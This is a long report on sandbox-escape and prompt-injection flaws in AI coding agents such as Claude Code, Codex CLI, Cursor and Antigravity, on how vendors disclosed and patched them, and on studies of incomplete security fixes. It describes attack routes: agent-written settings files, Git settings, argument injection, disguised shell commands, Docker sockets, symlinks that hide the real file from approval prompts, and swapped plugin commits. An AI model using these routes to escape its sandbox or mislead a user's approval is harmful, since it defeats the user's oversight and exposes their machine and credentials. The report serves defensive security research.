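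Antigravity is built on Microsoft's editor VS Code and inherited a feature that can run tasks whenever a project opens. It already had a denylist for its settings folder, but the list left out the file that defines those tasks. Adding the file would take one line. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, considers even an allowlist of writable files the wrong remedy, because it controls only what the agent writes. He wants the editor to stop automatically running settings that an agent wrote.

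The remaining Cursor flaw came from a compatibility feature. Claude Code has hooks, commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. Cohen (2026), in *The hook was already in the workspace*, found that Cursor ran hooks from a Claude Code settings file that the agent itself had written. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* confirms that Cursor did not ask for dedicated approval, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.5 out of 10.

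#### Agents that can write their own settings

Three months before Pillar's series, the security company Cymulate found the same weakness in how agents store their own settings. In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber first examined who could write to the file that defines Claude Code's hooks, then looked for the same arrangement in Gemini CLI and Codex CLI. All three agents let sandboxed code change settings that took effect outside the sandbox the next time the agent started.

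Claude Code on Linux and Codex CLI both protected existing settings but not the paths where new ones could be created. Claude Code protected the project's settings file only if the file existed when the session began. Most projects have no such file, so an attacker could create one. Codex CLI's file-writing tool could create the agent's settings folder in any project that lacked one, and those settings could name a command to run outside the sandbox or turn the sandbox off.

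Gemini CLI gave the sandbox write access to the user's personal settings folder, so a change made while working on one project took effect in all of them. The folder also held the user's Google login token, which sandboxed code could read. On Windows, Gemini CLI looked in the project folder first for the program that starts its container, so a program planted there with the right name would run before any sandbox existed.

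Anthropic fixed the Claude Code flaw, CVE-2026-25725, in 16 days. Google had not released a patch after 90 days. OpenAI closed the Codex report as informational, saying that such a change needs the user's approval, which Cymulate disputes. Kalendarov and colleagues recommend protecting every settings path, even if the file doesn't exist yet, and rejecting settings that appeared during a sandboxed session.

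Check Point Research found a related error in Codex CLI. Codex trusted a settings entry based on the file's location, so an attacker could get a harmless entry approved and later replace it with a malicious command.

#### One Git setting in seven more agents

According to grith, a company blog, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published eight ways to run code in seven coding agents on September 1, including Claude Code, Codex and Goose. All eight used the same Git setting that Cohen had used against Cursor. Four were still unpatched at publication, six weeks after Pillar's post.

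grith also tried the remedies. A Git safeguard from 2022 that people often recommend did not stop the attack. Clearing the setting every time the agent calls Git, as Claude Code does, did stop it. That is a good fix for this one setting, but Git has others that can start programs, including its own hooks and filters.

### Commands trusted by name

Many agents keep a list of commands they may run without asking the user. Codex CLI's list included five Git commands that normally only display information. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) describes how commands on the list skipped both user approval and the sandbox because they were assumed to be safe with any arguments, the options and values that follow a command's name. However, one of the five accepts an argument that makes it write to a file. An attacker could use this to change the repository's settings so that Git would later run the attacker's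 program.

Reviewers at Bugcrowd, which handles reports for OpenAI, could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing else in Codex would then stop the command. OpenAI accepted the report, agreed on a severity of 8.6 and released a fix on February 4, 28 days after receiving the report.

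Fogel suggests checking for dangerous arguments as the narrower fix, but warns that Git has a great many arguments and someone would have to examine each one. Removing Git from the list would close the gap but cause more prompts. OpenAI chose something in between. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in Mend.io's vulnerability database, Codex now inspects Git's arguments and requires approval unless the command only reads. This covers several commands and arguments beyond the reported one, but still depends on OpenAI knowing what each argument does.

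Cursor's agent had a flaw when it automatically ran commands from a similar list, according to the blog of Docker, the container software company. Pillar disclosed the flaw, CVE-2026-22708, in January 2026.

#### Argument injection in three kinds of check

In argument injection, an attacker keeps the approved command but supplies an argument that changes what it does. In October 2025, Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* reported this technique in three popular agents, which the security firm could not name because disclosure was still under way. RCE stands for remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. The testers required each attack to work with a single prompt.

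Each agent had a different kind of check. The first approved a broad list of commands by name, including one that runs a project's tests and can be told to use any program to do so. The second had a shorter list and filtered out well-known dangerous arguments, but it did not filter the arguments of two approved programs. The testers used one to write a file and the other to run it.

The third agent let the model supply only a search term, and the agent's own code built the command around it. But the code placed the term where the search program also accepted arguments, so the program treated any term that looked like an argument as one. Putting a standard end-of-arguments marker before the term fixes this case, whatever the term contains.

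Trail of Bits sees no comparable fix for lists of safe commands and calls filtering a cat-and-mouse game. It recommends a sandbox as the main defense. Where a sandbox isn't possible, it recommends the third agent's design with the marker added.

The second agent's file-writing gap was in the same Git command that Pillar reported in Codex CLI three months later. Without the agents' names, it is impossible to tell whether two products had the same flaw or both teams found it in one product.

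#### Proprietary agents

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two unnamed proprietary agent products in 2025. In both, the testers were able to run commands on the machines that hosted the agents.

The first product suggested fixes for problems that users reported on GitHub. Its developers had built an allowlist from the commands the agent used most during benchmark tests, then banned certain arguments. Two of the allowed programs, `find` and `sed`, could still start other programs. The developers had banned the best-known way of doing this with `find` but left a less familiar one available. The container around the agent was also weak, and the testers reached copies of other customers' code from it.

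An attacker could start the attack by posting a problem report with hidden instructions. The owner of the code had to tag the report before the agent would read it, and the developers treated the tag as consent to anything the agent did. But the web page did not display those instructions, so the owner could not know what they were consenting to.

The second product let customers build their own agents and run arbitrary Python. Its container had few restrictions, which is further evidence that vendors deploy agents with poor isolation. It had no command check to bypass, so it provides no evidence about argument injection. Eykholt and colleagues also reviewed the design of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as of February 2026. They warn that an attacker could in theory make OpenClaw rewrite its own settings, because its main session runs outside any sandbox by default.

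### Text that the shell rewrites

The agents Trail of Bits tested generally started programs directly. Many others pass the model's command to a shell, which removes quotation marks, replaces variables with their values and runs any nested commands before running the result. If the command is checked before the shell processes it, the checked text may be quite different from what the shell runs.

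Adversa AI's *GuardFall* measured the consequences in June 2026. The security company had found such a flaw in Hermes, an open-source agent that checked commands against about thirty forbidden patterns. It then surveyed ten more open-source agents, chosen by their popularity on GitHub. The researchers extracted each agent's check from the published code and fed it five kinds of disguised commands. Four kinds relied on the shell's rewriting or on passing decoded text to the shell. The fifth did the same damage with less familiar programs, much like argument injection. Where a check failed, the researchers confirmed the result by running the whole agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model.

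| Design | Agents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden patterns compared with the raw text | Hermes, opencode, Goose | opencode let through 16 of 16 test commands and Goose 22 of 23; Hermes failed on all five kinds |
| Patterns compared after splitting the command into words | Cline (optional check), Roo-Code | Cline let through 2 of 13 and Roo-Code 4 of 18 |
| No automatic check | Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | Only the user's approval protects the machine, and the user can turn it off |
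| Commands run in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | The machine is safe by default and exposed in a "local" mode |
| Evaluation that imitates the shell | Continue | None of 21 ran without approval |

Adversa AI counts ten of eleven agents as exploitable, which is accurate but combines several situations. Five agents had a check that the tests defeated, three had no such check, and two were vulnerable only after someone had turned off their container. The attacks also worked only if the model complied and the agent ran commands without asking. The model refused blunt requests to delete files but often complied when the same command looked like a routine step in building a project.

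Cline's optional check provides the best comparison in the survey, because Adversa ran the same 13 commands against two configurations of it. Two commands got through when the check used both an allowlist and a denylist, and eight got through when it used only the denylist. The product and researchers were also the same, so the difference comes from the lists.

Continue did best because its check does some of the same parsing as the shell. It splits the command into words as the shell would and asks for approval if any word contains a variable. It evaluates nested commands separately, treats sending output to an interpreter as risky, and then checks the command against a list of forbidden operations. A few disguised commands still get past it, and it often asks for approval of harmless ones. Continue's command-line version has an automatic mode that ignores these requests for approval. In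 that mode, 18 of 24 attack commands ran or would have run, and the forbidden list blocked only the other 6.

### Privileged local services

Codex CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI avoided Antigravity's mistake by starting from a closed profile, so Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, looked for a program that would act for the agent. He chose Docker Desktop, which many programmers keep running in the background to manage containers. It takes requests through a local connection called a socket and has much broader access to the user's files than the agent does.

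The sandbox designs relied on the assumption that limiting the agent's own programs would limit the agent's effects. With network access switched on, the agent could ask Docker to start a container that could read and change the user's whole home folder. Nearly the same attack worked on all three products.

Cursor blocked access to the Docker socket, and the attack failed on the next build. OpenAI agreed that the behavior was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because the behavior depends on configuration. Google considered the risk documented. Cohen and colleagues' summary lists the issue as fixed, and Techzine reported it as resolved, but in Lisichkin's account only Cursor made a change.

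Blocking one socket is a narrow fix, since a programmer's computer may also run databases, build services and phone emulators in the background. To cover the whole class of vulnerability, the sandbox would have to refuse connections to every privileged local service the user has not specifically allowed. OpenAI says its current permissions work that way for sockets. If so, Codex has the broader protection by default and loses it when a user opens the Docker socket.

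### The mismatch between checker and interpreter

In nearly all of these flaws, one component checks a representation of an action, and another then interprets the action differently or acts on its result. For example, Cursor's rule checked a path, but Git followed a pointer. Codex's list checked only the command's name and ignored the arguments, which Git also uses.

Longer lists often don't help because a check must treat two actions alike if what it reads about them is the same. If one of those actions stays within the sandbox's limits and the other breaks them, the check will be wrong about one, however carefully its authors wrote the list. Codex's old list gave the same answer for a Git command that displayed a change and one that overwrote a file, because it read only the part they had in common. OpenAI could either read more of the command or stop automatically approving either version.

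Disguised shell commands are hard to catch for a different reason, which is that the check has the full text but must predict how the shell will interpret it. That can depend on variables and files the check doesn't read. Continue reduces the problem by imitating the shell and asking the user when the result is uncertain. Adversa AI reports that without imitating the shell, a check with thirty patterns fails as often as one with three.

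For project settings, understanding exactly what the agent is doing may not be enough to prevent harm. Writing a small text file in the project is harmless at first. The harm comes later, if an editor or Git treats the file as an instruction, and that depends on which programs the user has installed. Lisichkin and Cohen therefore direct their broader fixes at the program that reads the file. The file-writing tool in the earlier example was easier to repair because the operating system both resolved the path and wrote the file, so only the operating system's interpretation mattered.

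### How far the evidence goes

The audits differ considerably in how they chose their targets and in how much outside confirmation they have.

| Audit | Sample | Method | Flawed products | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail of Bits | Popular agents, unnamed | Manual attacks with a single prompt | 3 | None public |
| Eykholt and colleagues | 2 proprietary agents, unnamed | Penetration tests, with access to the first product's code | 2 | None public |
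| Kalendarov and colleagues | 3 command-line agents | Search for one known weakness | 3 | Anthropic's fix and CVE-2026-25725 |
| Adversa AI | 11 open-source agents | Test commands run against each check, then live attacks | 10 | None reported, but the code is public |
| Cohen and colleagues | 4 coding agents | Manual research over several months | 4 | Fixes for 5 of 9 cases, including CVE-2026-48124 |

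Most of these researchers, like those behind the case histories, have a commercial reason to publish failures. Cymulate added simulations of its attacks to its product the day it published the attacks, and Pillar, whose series describes the handovers between agents and other programs as unguarded, sells software that monitors them. Even so, vendors had to reproduce an attack before they could fix it, and Google classed both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities, though it lowered their severity. But Pillar and Trail of Bits don't say how many products they attacked without success, so "four of four" and "three of three" are not failure rates.

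Adversa's survey comes closest to measuring how common the flaws are. It chose products by popularity, named the one that held up and published the disguises that had failed. Hermes should be left out of the count because its flaw prompted the survey. Nine of the remaining ten agents failed, and four of those nine had a check that the tests defeated. This result covers only popular open-source agents in May 2026.

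The products are also less independent than their number suggests. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* counts three vendors behind Pillar's four tools, and Antigravity inherited its task feature from VS Code. Eykholt and colleagues observe that proprietary agents often borrow from open-source ones or begin as copies of them, so some repeated flaws may be a single mistake that spread through shared code. The strongest evidence against that explanation is that Claude Code and Codex CLI both failed to protect settings that did not exist yet. Anthropic and OpenAI had enforced that protection in different parts of their products, one in the Linux sandbox and the other in a file-writing tool.

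## What vendors do with a report, and why the fix is usually narrow

A researcher who finds the same flaw in several agents has to report it to each vendor separately. Each vendor then decides on its own whether it is a flaw, what to change and whether to tell its users. Disclosure records show these decisions by giving a dated account of who reported what and how the vendor answered. Researchers write most of these records, so the only account of a vendor's reasons is often a quoted reply or two. The most useful records show how several vendors answered the same report.

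### One misleading link in six assistants

Wiz's *GhostApproval* (July 8, 2026) describes one flaw in six coding assistants. The attack uses a symbolic link, the redirecting file from the earlier path example. A downloaded project can contain a link with a harmless name. When an agent edits what looks like an ordinary file, it actually changes the file the link points to, which may control who can log in to the computer.

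Human approval should have caught this, but it failed in all six products. Three assistants asked for consent but showed only the link's name. Two changed the file first and then offered to undo the change, and one didn't ask. In several cases the model had already detected the problem. Claude Code's reasoning text identified the link and where it led, but the approval prompt shown to the user left that out.

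| Product | What the user saw | Vendor's answer by July 8 | Days from report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button after the change | Fixed, CVE-2026-12958 | 83 to the fix |
| Google Antigravity | A request that named only the link | Fixed, CVE under consideration | 85 to the fix |
| Cursor | A proposed edit that named only the link | Fixed, CVE-2026-50549 | 98 to the fix |
| Claude Code | A request that named only the link | Rejected | 1 to the rejection |
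| Augment | Nothing | Acknowledged, no fix | 144 and still open |
| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons after the change | Acknowledged, no fix | 128 and still open |

Wiz, a cloud security company, says Amazon, Google and Cursor fixed the flaw promptly. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone used it in real attacks. Neither account describes what the three companies changed, so it is hard to tell how broad the fixes are. Wiz's own advice is broad. It recommends that coding tools resolve every link before asking the user, warn when the real file lies outside the project, and never write before the user agrees.

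Anthropic rejected the report as outside Claude Code's threat model, which defines the attacks the product should withstand, because the user had confirmed at startup that they trusted the folder and had then approved the edit. Anthropic made the same distinction when it fixed the three earlier attacks, which took effect before the user was asked whether they trusted the folder. The argument is partly convincing, because someone who trusts a project will probably let the agent run its tests, and a hostile test can do as much damage as a hostile link.

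Wiz replies that consent requires accurate information. If trusting the folder authorized every edit, Claude Code would have no reason to ask about individual ones. Since it does ask, the user needs to know which file will change, and Wiz seems right on that narrower point.

Since at least version 2.1.173, Claude Code has resolved links and warned before writing to sensitive files. Sources disagree about when the warning was added. Anthropic told Wiz on July 7 that an internal review had led it to ship the warning in version 2.1.32 on February 5, nine days before the report. But Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected, and ITPro dates the warning to around the time of publication. Anthropic's February reply, as Wiz quotes it, was about the user's responsibility and did not mention a warning.

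### Plugin4Shell and its four answers

In September, four vendors had to respond to Plugin4Shell, a flaw that attackers can exploit without an approval prompt or hostile text. It is therefore not a sandbox escape prompt, but it likewise lets an attacker run code with the programmer's rights.

Coding agents can install plugins, which add tools and instructions, from catalogs called marketplaces. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one commit, a saved version of the code that Git identifies by a 40-character string. Pinning is supposed to ensure that users run the code somebody reviewed. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* describes a flaw that the security company AIR found in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned commit from Git but never checked that they had received it. Git allows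 other labels to look like a commit's identifier, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code while the pin still appeared intact.

Claude Code and Codex also update plugins in the background by default, so the swap could reach people who had installed the plugin long before. The attacker needs control of the repository. AIR, which sells its own plugin marketplace and filter, argues that this is realistic. In separate research, it counted 925 skills (packaged instructions for agents) that outsiders had taken over from their original maintainers.

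AIR reported the flaw to all four vendors in June, and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compares their answers with the public record. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179, dated June 16, and published nine release notes without mentioning it. OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0 and listed the change as verification of plugin checkouts. Google replied in August that it had deprecated Gemini CLI and would not patch it. Google directs users to Antigravity, which has no plugin pinning to bypass, but every existing copy of Gemini CLI remains vulnerable.

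Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had not released a fix for Copilot. According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, GitHub replied that its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit identifiers. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere.

GitHub's rule bans one kind of confusing name on one host. OpenAI's check compares the downloaded code with the code the marketplace pinned, so it works on any host and for any confusing name, including the different kind that affected Gemini CLI. If the check runs on every install and update, it ensures that the agent installs only the pinned code. It was also a small change, so a broad fix doesn't have to take much work.

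### Two holes in Claude Code's network sandbox

Two flaws broke the host allowlist in Claude Code's network sandbox from October 20, 2025, the day the sandbox became generally available.

One bypass affected users who left the allowlist empty because they wanted no network access. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that the sandbox treated this setting as permission to contact everything. The code used the same check, whether the list had any entries, to decide both whether to run the filtering proxy and whether to restrict the network. An empty list needs no proxy, so the code dropped the restriction too. Anthropic separated the two decisions and shipped the fix to Claude Code users on November 26, five days after a report from Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs. Another developer had raised the problem on GitHub three days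 before Guan, which is probably why SecurityWeek credits someone other than Guan with the discovery.

The other flaw affected allowlists with wildcards, which cover every host under one domain. The filter approved a host name by checking its ending, but the operating system stopped reading at a special character in the middle, so it could connect to a different host from the one the filter had approved. The audits found the same mismatch between checker and interpreter in commands and paths. Combined with prompt injection, the flaw could have let an attacker send out any credentials or source code that the sandbox could read.

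Anthropic says that its security team found and fixed this second hole without outside help. It published the change to its sandbox-runtime library on March 27, 2026, and shipped it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on March 31. Guan filed his report on April 3, and Anthropic closed it as a duplicate. Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90, but *Even Claude agrees* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Guan does not dispute Anthropic's timeline. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the company was not only reacting to reports. Even so, both holes were in the product throughout the first 37 days, and 125 days passed between the two fixes.

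Guan objects to what Anthropic told users. Anthropic obtained a CVE identifier for the empty-list flaw, CVE-2025-66479, but it covered only the sandbox-runtime library. Guan asked for a separate one for Claude Code, and Anthropic refused because the root cause was in the library. The wildcard flaw got no identifier and no mention in the release notes.

### What users lose when a fix ships silently

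An advisory is a vendor's public notice of a flaw, the versions it affects and the remedy. Vendors can argue against publishing one because many agents update themselves, so most users get the fix anyway, and a notice might alert attackers before slower users have updated. This argument is weaker when the code is public. Anthropic told Lyons that anyone can view the change to its library. An attacker who studies such changes can work out what the flaw was, but an ordinary user has no reason to look.

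The users most at risk are those who don't update automatically. A company that tests each version before installing it will hurry to install a security fix but probably not an update for smoother scrolling, as Digital Matters points out about Claude Code 2.1.179. Automatic scanners miss unpublished flaws because they compare installed versions with published ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that on September 28 Anomaly, the developer of the open-source coding agent OpenCode, fixed a flaw that Pillar Security rates 9.8 out of 10. Anomaly issued neither a CVE nor an advisory, so scanners and dependency alerts will not flag the vulnerable versions.

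Updating also doesn't undo any earlier theft of data. Guan advises anyone who used a wildcard allowlist on a machine with credentials to assume that data may have been stolen at any time in the period of about five and a half months. That means searching old network logs and replacing keys, which nobody will do without knowing that the vulnerability existed.

Guan goes further and tells Lyons that a sandbox with a hole is worse than no sandbox, because its users think they have a boundary. This is too strong as a general rule, since a leaky sandbox still stops accidents and attackers who don't know about the leak. It is more persuasive for people who let the agent near their secrets only because they trusted the sandbox. Guan doesn't demand a CVE for every flaw and accepts that vendors differ on assigning them, but he considers an advisory essential.

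The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that Google and Microsoft, like Anthropic, paid researchers for finding flaws in agents and then did not publicize the flaws. This also hampers research on incomplete fixes, because outsiders can hardly test a patch they don't know exists.

### Why the fixes come one at a time

The simplest explanation for a narrow fix is that a report describes one trigger, and engineers fix what the report describes. n8n's first patch and OpenAI's rule against altered web addresses both fit this explanation well. Researchers can also split one root cause across several reports, as Wiz did when it sent Augment one report about reading through links and, two days later, another about writing through them.

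OpenCode's fix shows both approaches in one release. The agent passed web addresses from outside servers to a Windows shell, which could interpret part of an address as a command. Anomaly added a check on the type of address, but Pillar's researchers told Infosecurity Magazine that an attack could hide in an address of a normal type. An updated library stopped the attack by quoting the whole address before the shell reads it. OpenAI's plugin check is a clearer exception to the pattern of narrow fixes. AIR showed OpenAI one confusing name, and OpenAI responded with a test that doesn't depend on names. Vendors can therefore fix more than the reported attack, though a report makes it easy to settle for a narrow fix.

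The way flaws are counted may also be part of the explanation, since CVEs and bounties cover single flaws in single products. By the time Wiz published, GhostApproval had two CVE numbers for six products. Digital Matters found none for Plugin4Shell, which affected four. Bounty programs pay for new flaws and close repeat reports as duplicates, which probably explains why reports keep arriving one by one. Counting explains the narrow patches less well, since these records contain no case of an engineer choosing a smaller fix for that reason.

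For lists of approved commands, a feature that users want often stands in the way of a broader fix. Cursor describes its command allowlist as best-effort, in effect admitting that some commands will get past it. To make the list a real boundary, Cursor would have to ask users for approval more often or confine every command regardless of its name. OpenAI had much the same choice with Codex's Git commands.

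A similar trade-off may have slowed Windsurf's response, since its edits appear immediately and the user can reject them later. But Amazon Q had much the same design, and Amazon fixed the flaw in 83 days. Such a trade-off doesn't explain the other cases, because Cursor and Claude Code lose nothing by showing a link's real destination, and users are unlikely to notice the moment it takes to verify a plugin.

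Vendors also dispute that an attack crossed a boundary at all. Anthropic did so over GhostApproval, Anomaly told Pillar that malicious external servers were outside OpenCode's threat model, and OpenAI closed Cymulate's report on Codex settings as informational. Vendors may still change the product after such a dispute. Claude Code now warns about links, and Anomaly patched OpenCode within about a month of the report. The dispute affects disclosure, because a vendor that sees no vulnerability has nothing to announce and can ship the change as routine hardening. The vendor also hasn't committed to an invariant, so a researcher who later finds a variant may have to argue the same point again.

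The last explanation is that nobody is responsible for a flaw that several vendors share. The best evidence comes from AISLE, a company that uses AI to search code for flaws. It reported one flaw to Cursor and to Microsoft, which makes the editor VS Code. The flaw persisted into 2026, when it turned up in Google's Antigravity, a new product built on VS Code, even though Microsoft already knew about it. Google and Cursor fixed it as soon as they heard, and Microsoft somewhat later.

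Responsibility for Plugin4Shell is spread even more widely. Git permits the confusing names, some hosting sites forbid them, marketplaces set the pins, and agents install the plugins. GitHub's answer about its own platform is true, but some Copilot users are still exposed. Unclear ownership can't explain everything, though. Anthropic owns both Claude Code and the library with the empty-list flaw, yet Claude Code's users got no warning from the notice about the library.

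Some delays may happen simply because reports wait in a queue. Windsurf's maker, Cognition, took 113 days to acknowledge Wiz's report. Cursor fixed its part of GhostApproval in 98 days, but according to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, it left another serious flaw unpatched for more than six months and responded in detail only after Mindgard had published the flaw. Mindgard found that flaw, so this is one side of the story. If it is accurate, Cursor handled two serious reports very differently, and none of the five explanations accounts for that.

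### When a redesign follows

A narrow fix can be the right first response. Anthropic closed the empty-list hole five days after Guan's report by separating two decisions in the code. If it had rebuilt the network sandbox first, everyone who relied on that setting would have stayed exposed in the meantime. A small patch is also easier to test than a new design, and the vendor can still address the root cause later.

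Some vendors did return to the broader problem. n8n moved server-side expressions to an isolated engine roughly half a year after its first patch, with several bypasses in between. OpenAI went from a rule about altered addresses to one about where an address came from. Anthropic answered three different reports about project settings with one rule.

In other cases, vendors have not taken the second step, or at least not publicly. OpenAI refined Codex's list of safe Git commands but kept the list. Anthropic repaired the two holes in Claude Code's allowlist separately, and no redesign of the filter appears in the disclosure records. According to The Next Web, Google left Pillar's two Antigravity findings unpatched because it considered them hard to exploit.

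Google's retirement of Gemini CLI exchanges one set of weaknesses for another, even though it looks like a redesign. Users who move to Antigravity are no longer exposed to the pinning flaw, but they lose Gemini CLI's stricter macOS profile, which had blocked the storage attack that worked on Antigravity.

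## How often security fixes prove incomplete

Public vulnerability databases list patches whether or not they worked, so researchers can use them to estimate roughly how often fixes fail, which they can't do from disclosure records. Studies using these databases have found that from under 1% to about 6% of security patches in ordinary software were incomplete. The range is wide largely because the studies started with different sets of patches and counted different things as failures.

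### Patches that developers had to edit again

Woo, Choi and Lee (2025) of Korea University, in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, started with 8,100 patches from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's extended version of the CVE catalog. The patches covered seven programming languages and 2,538 repositories. The researchers searched each project's later history for changes to the same place in the code, to find patches that the developers themselves had treated as unfinished.

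To design the search, the researchers studied 236 pairs of patches in which the second openly corrected the first. In 72% of the pairs, the second patch changed the same lines in the same function. Their program therefore flags a patch if a later change to the same function, near the same lines, removes something the patch added or restores something it removed. The researchers checked every hit by hand.

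Of the 8,100 patches, 476 (5.9%) had such a follow-up. For 239 patches, or 3.0% of the total, the follow-up seemed security-related. The other follow-ups mostly tidied the code or repaired compilation errors. Even 3.0% may be too high, because a follow-up counted as security-related if its description contained a word such as "fix" or "bug", which programmers use for all sorts of changes. Only 72 of the 354 follow-ups counted as security-related named the earlier patch or its CVE.

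Other features of the method make the count too low. It leaves out pairs that were already public knowledge, and it can't detect a gap that nobody has noticed. It also misses follow-up fixes in a different function, where a developer would usually have to repair a second route to the same boundary. Many of the agent flaws in the case histories and audits were second routes of this kind.

The rate also varies widely between projects. The Linux kernel, the remote-desktop program rdesktop and the image tool ImageMagick account for 332 of the 476 unreliable patches. More than 90% of the 476 were in projects written in C or C++, although those languages made up only 55% of the sample. That works out to roughly 10% of the C and C++ patches and about 1% of the rest. Most of the underlying flaws were memory errors, which are common in C and C++. For cross-site scripting, a web flaw with well-known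 remedies, Woo and colleagues found only 5 unreliable patches among 1,034.

One of their examples closely resembles the sandbox cases. In 2018, the developers of Electron, a tool for building desktop programs, used a denylist to block web addresses that could run commands on a user's machine. The denylist mishandled uppercase and lowercase letters, so attackers could still get past it, and the developers published a second patch under a new CVE number.

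Public vulnerability databases disclosed only 86 of the 557 follow-ups to the 476 patches. The median follow-up came 64 days after the original patch, and the average delay was 168 days. Anyone who copied the original patch into another project before the follow-up came out, or afterward without knowing about it, kept the flaw. The researchers found 302 pieces of incompletely patched code in the latest versions of 95 popular projects.

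### Several patches under one CVE

A CVE entry that links to more than one patch may also be a sign of an incomplete fix. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 25,113 CVEs with open-source patches up to May 2025 and found that 1,646 of them, about one in fifteen, had more than one patch. Three security researchers then read all of these records and sorted them by cause.

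| Why there were several patches | Records |
|---|---|
| The same fix for different branches or projects | 830 |
| The first patch was incomplete | 641 |
| A separate update to documentation or tests | 128 |
| The first patch introduced a new bug | 119 |
| Similar code elsewhere in the same branch | 30 |
| A temporary workaround, then the real fix | 16 |

Some records belong to more than one category. The largest category mostly reflects how projects organize their work. ImageMagick, for example, maintains three versions at once, and each needs its own copy of a fix. The 641 incomplete fixes make up 39% of the records with several patches but only 2.6% of all 25,113 records, so citing 39% as the failure rate for security fixes would exaggerate the problem fifteenfold.

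Qi and colleagues give the time from first patch to last for 518 of these incomplete fixes. In 336 cases it was less than a day, which probably means that a programmer noticed a mistake rather than that an attacker found a way around a released patch. The other 182 took longer than a day, and 37 of those took more than 30 days.

The first patch for CVE-2012-0038, a flaw in a Linux file system, was among those that took longer to correct. The file system read a number from disk that could be far too large, so the patch set a maximum. But the code stored the number as a signed integer, so a very large value could become negative and pass the check. The developers changed the number's type 18 days later. Many sandbox flaws also arise because a check tests one representation of a value when a different one is dangerous.

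This count probably misses many of the bypasses that matter most for sandboxes. It includes only follow-up patches listed under the original CVE, but a bypass of a patch often gets a new CVE. Electron's second patch had its own CVE, as did n8n's fix for each later bypass of its checks. Each CVE in such a series can look like a flaw that one patch fixed.

The records also depend on people who may not care about them. When a user pointed out that one CVE linked to the wrong patch, the vendor declined to correct it and replied, "I only care about fixing problems, I don't care much about the bookkeeping." Qi says in Help Net Security's *Multi-patch vulnerability fixes can leave open source exposed* (2026) that the study measures how long software stayed exposed and found no direct evidence that attackers used the gaps.

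#### Software that looks for incomplete fixes

If a program could recognize an incomplete fix on the day of release, developers wouldn't have to wait for a bypass to expose it. Qi and colleagues tested seven machine-learning models that classify code as vulnerable or safe. They trained the models on ordinary flaws that had one patch each, then had them classify code from just before and just after the last patch in each series that began with an incomplete fix.

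All seven models scored below 50% accuracy. CodeBERT, for example, recognized 39% of ordinary flaws but only 10% of those left by incomplete fixes. Devign found 63% of the flaws left by incomplete fixes but also flagged about two-thirds of the fully repaired code. The models often gave a function the same label before the first patch, between patches and after the last one, because each patch changed only a small part of it.

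Tools that search for copies of a known flaw did somewhat better. Help Net Security reports that FIRE, one of two such tools in the study, found about 52% of the remaining vulnerable places when given the first patch, compared with 90% in its usual tests. The study left out large language models because they might have seen the public fixes during training, so these results don't show how well a current model would do.

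### Fixes that a later advisory called broken

Help Net Security's *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* describes the most recent count. Oren Yomtov of the security company Terra Security searched every published CVE record and every advisory reviewed by GitHub for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or open to bypass. Such reports were rare and steady for years, but in 2026 the share of open-source fixes on GitHub later reported broken rose about eightfold.

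ITPro's *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’* describes Yomtov's chart, in which the share of patches reported broken within 90 days rose from below 0.5% to 2.3%, with the jump coming after March. If the eightfold figure refers to the same data, the earlier share was about 0.3%. The wider CVE records show the same jump in the same year. The 90-day limit treats old and new patches equally but leaves out many late discoveries. In the Korean data, nearly a third of follow-up patches came more than 100 days after the original.

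Yomtov also found that denylist fixes, which list inputs to reject, break unusually often. Two types of flaw stand out, and developers usually repair both with denylists. In server-side request forgery, an attacker makes a server contact an address of the attacker's choosing. In prototype pollution, an attacker changes the shared template from which JavaScript objects inherit their properties.

In March 2026, Roundcube, an open-source email program, received an incomplete fix for a request-forgery flaw. The fix blocked links to private network addresses but missed other ways of writing the same addresses, as well as domain names that resolve to them. Roundcube's developers closed those gaps only after three more CVEs, in May, July and August. The same problem arises when an agent's network proxy must determine from a host name which machine a program will reach.

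PentesterLab (2026), a training site for security testers, describes a similar pattern from practice. Over the previous 12 months, its writer kept finding broken fixes, mostly for request forgery and directory traversal, a flaw that lets a file path reach outside its permitted folder. The writer rarely gets a CVE for reporting such a bypass, so some bypasses are missing from the statistics.

Even a bypass with its own CVE can be hard to connect to the failed patch. In February 2026, Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that a hacking group was already using. The internet company Akamai found a way around the patch, which Microsoft fixed in April under a new CVE number. Microsoft didn't mention the earlier flaw in the new advisory, so a search for advisories that mention a failed fix could easily miss it.

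### How attention changes the count

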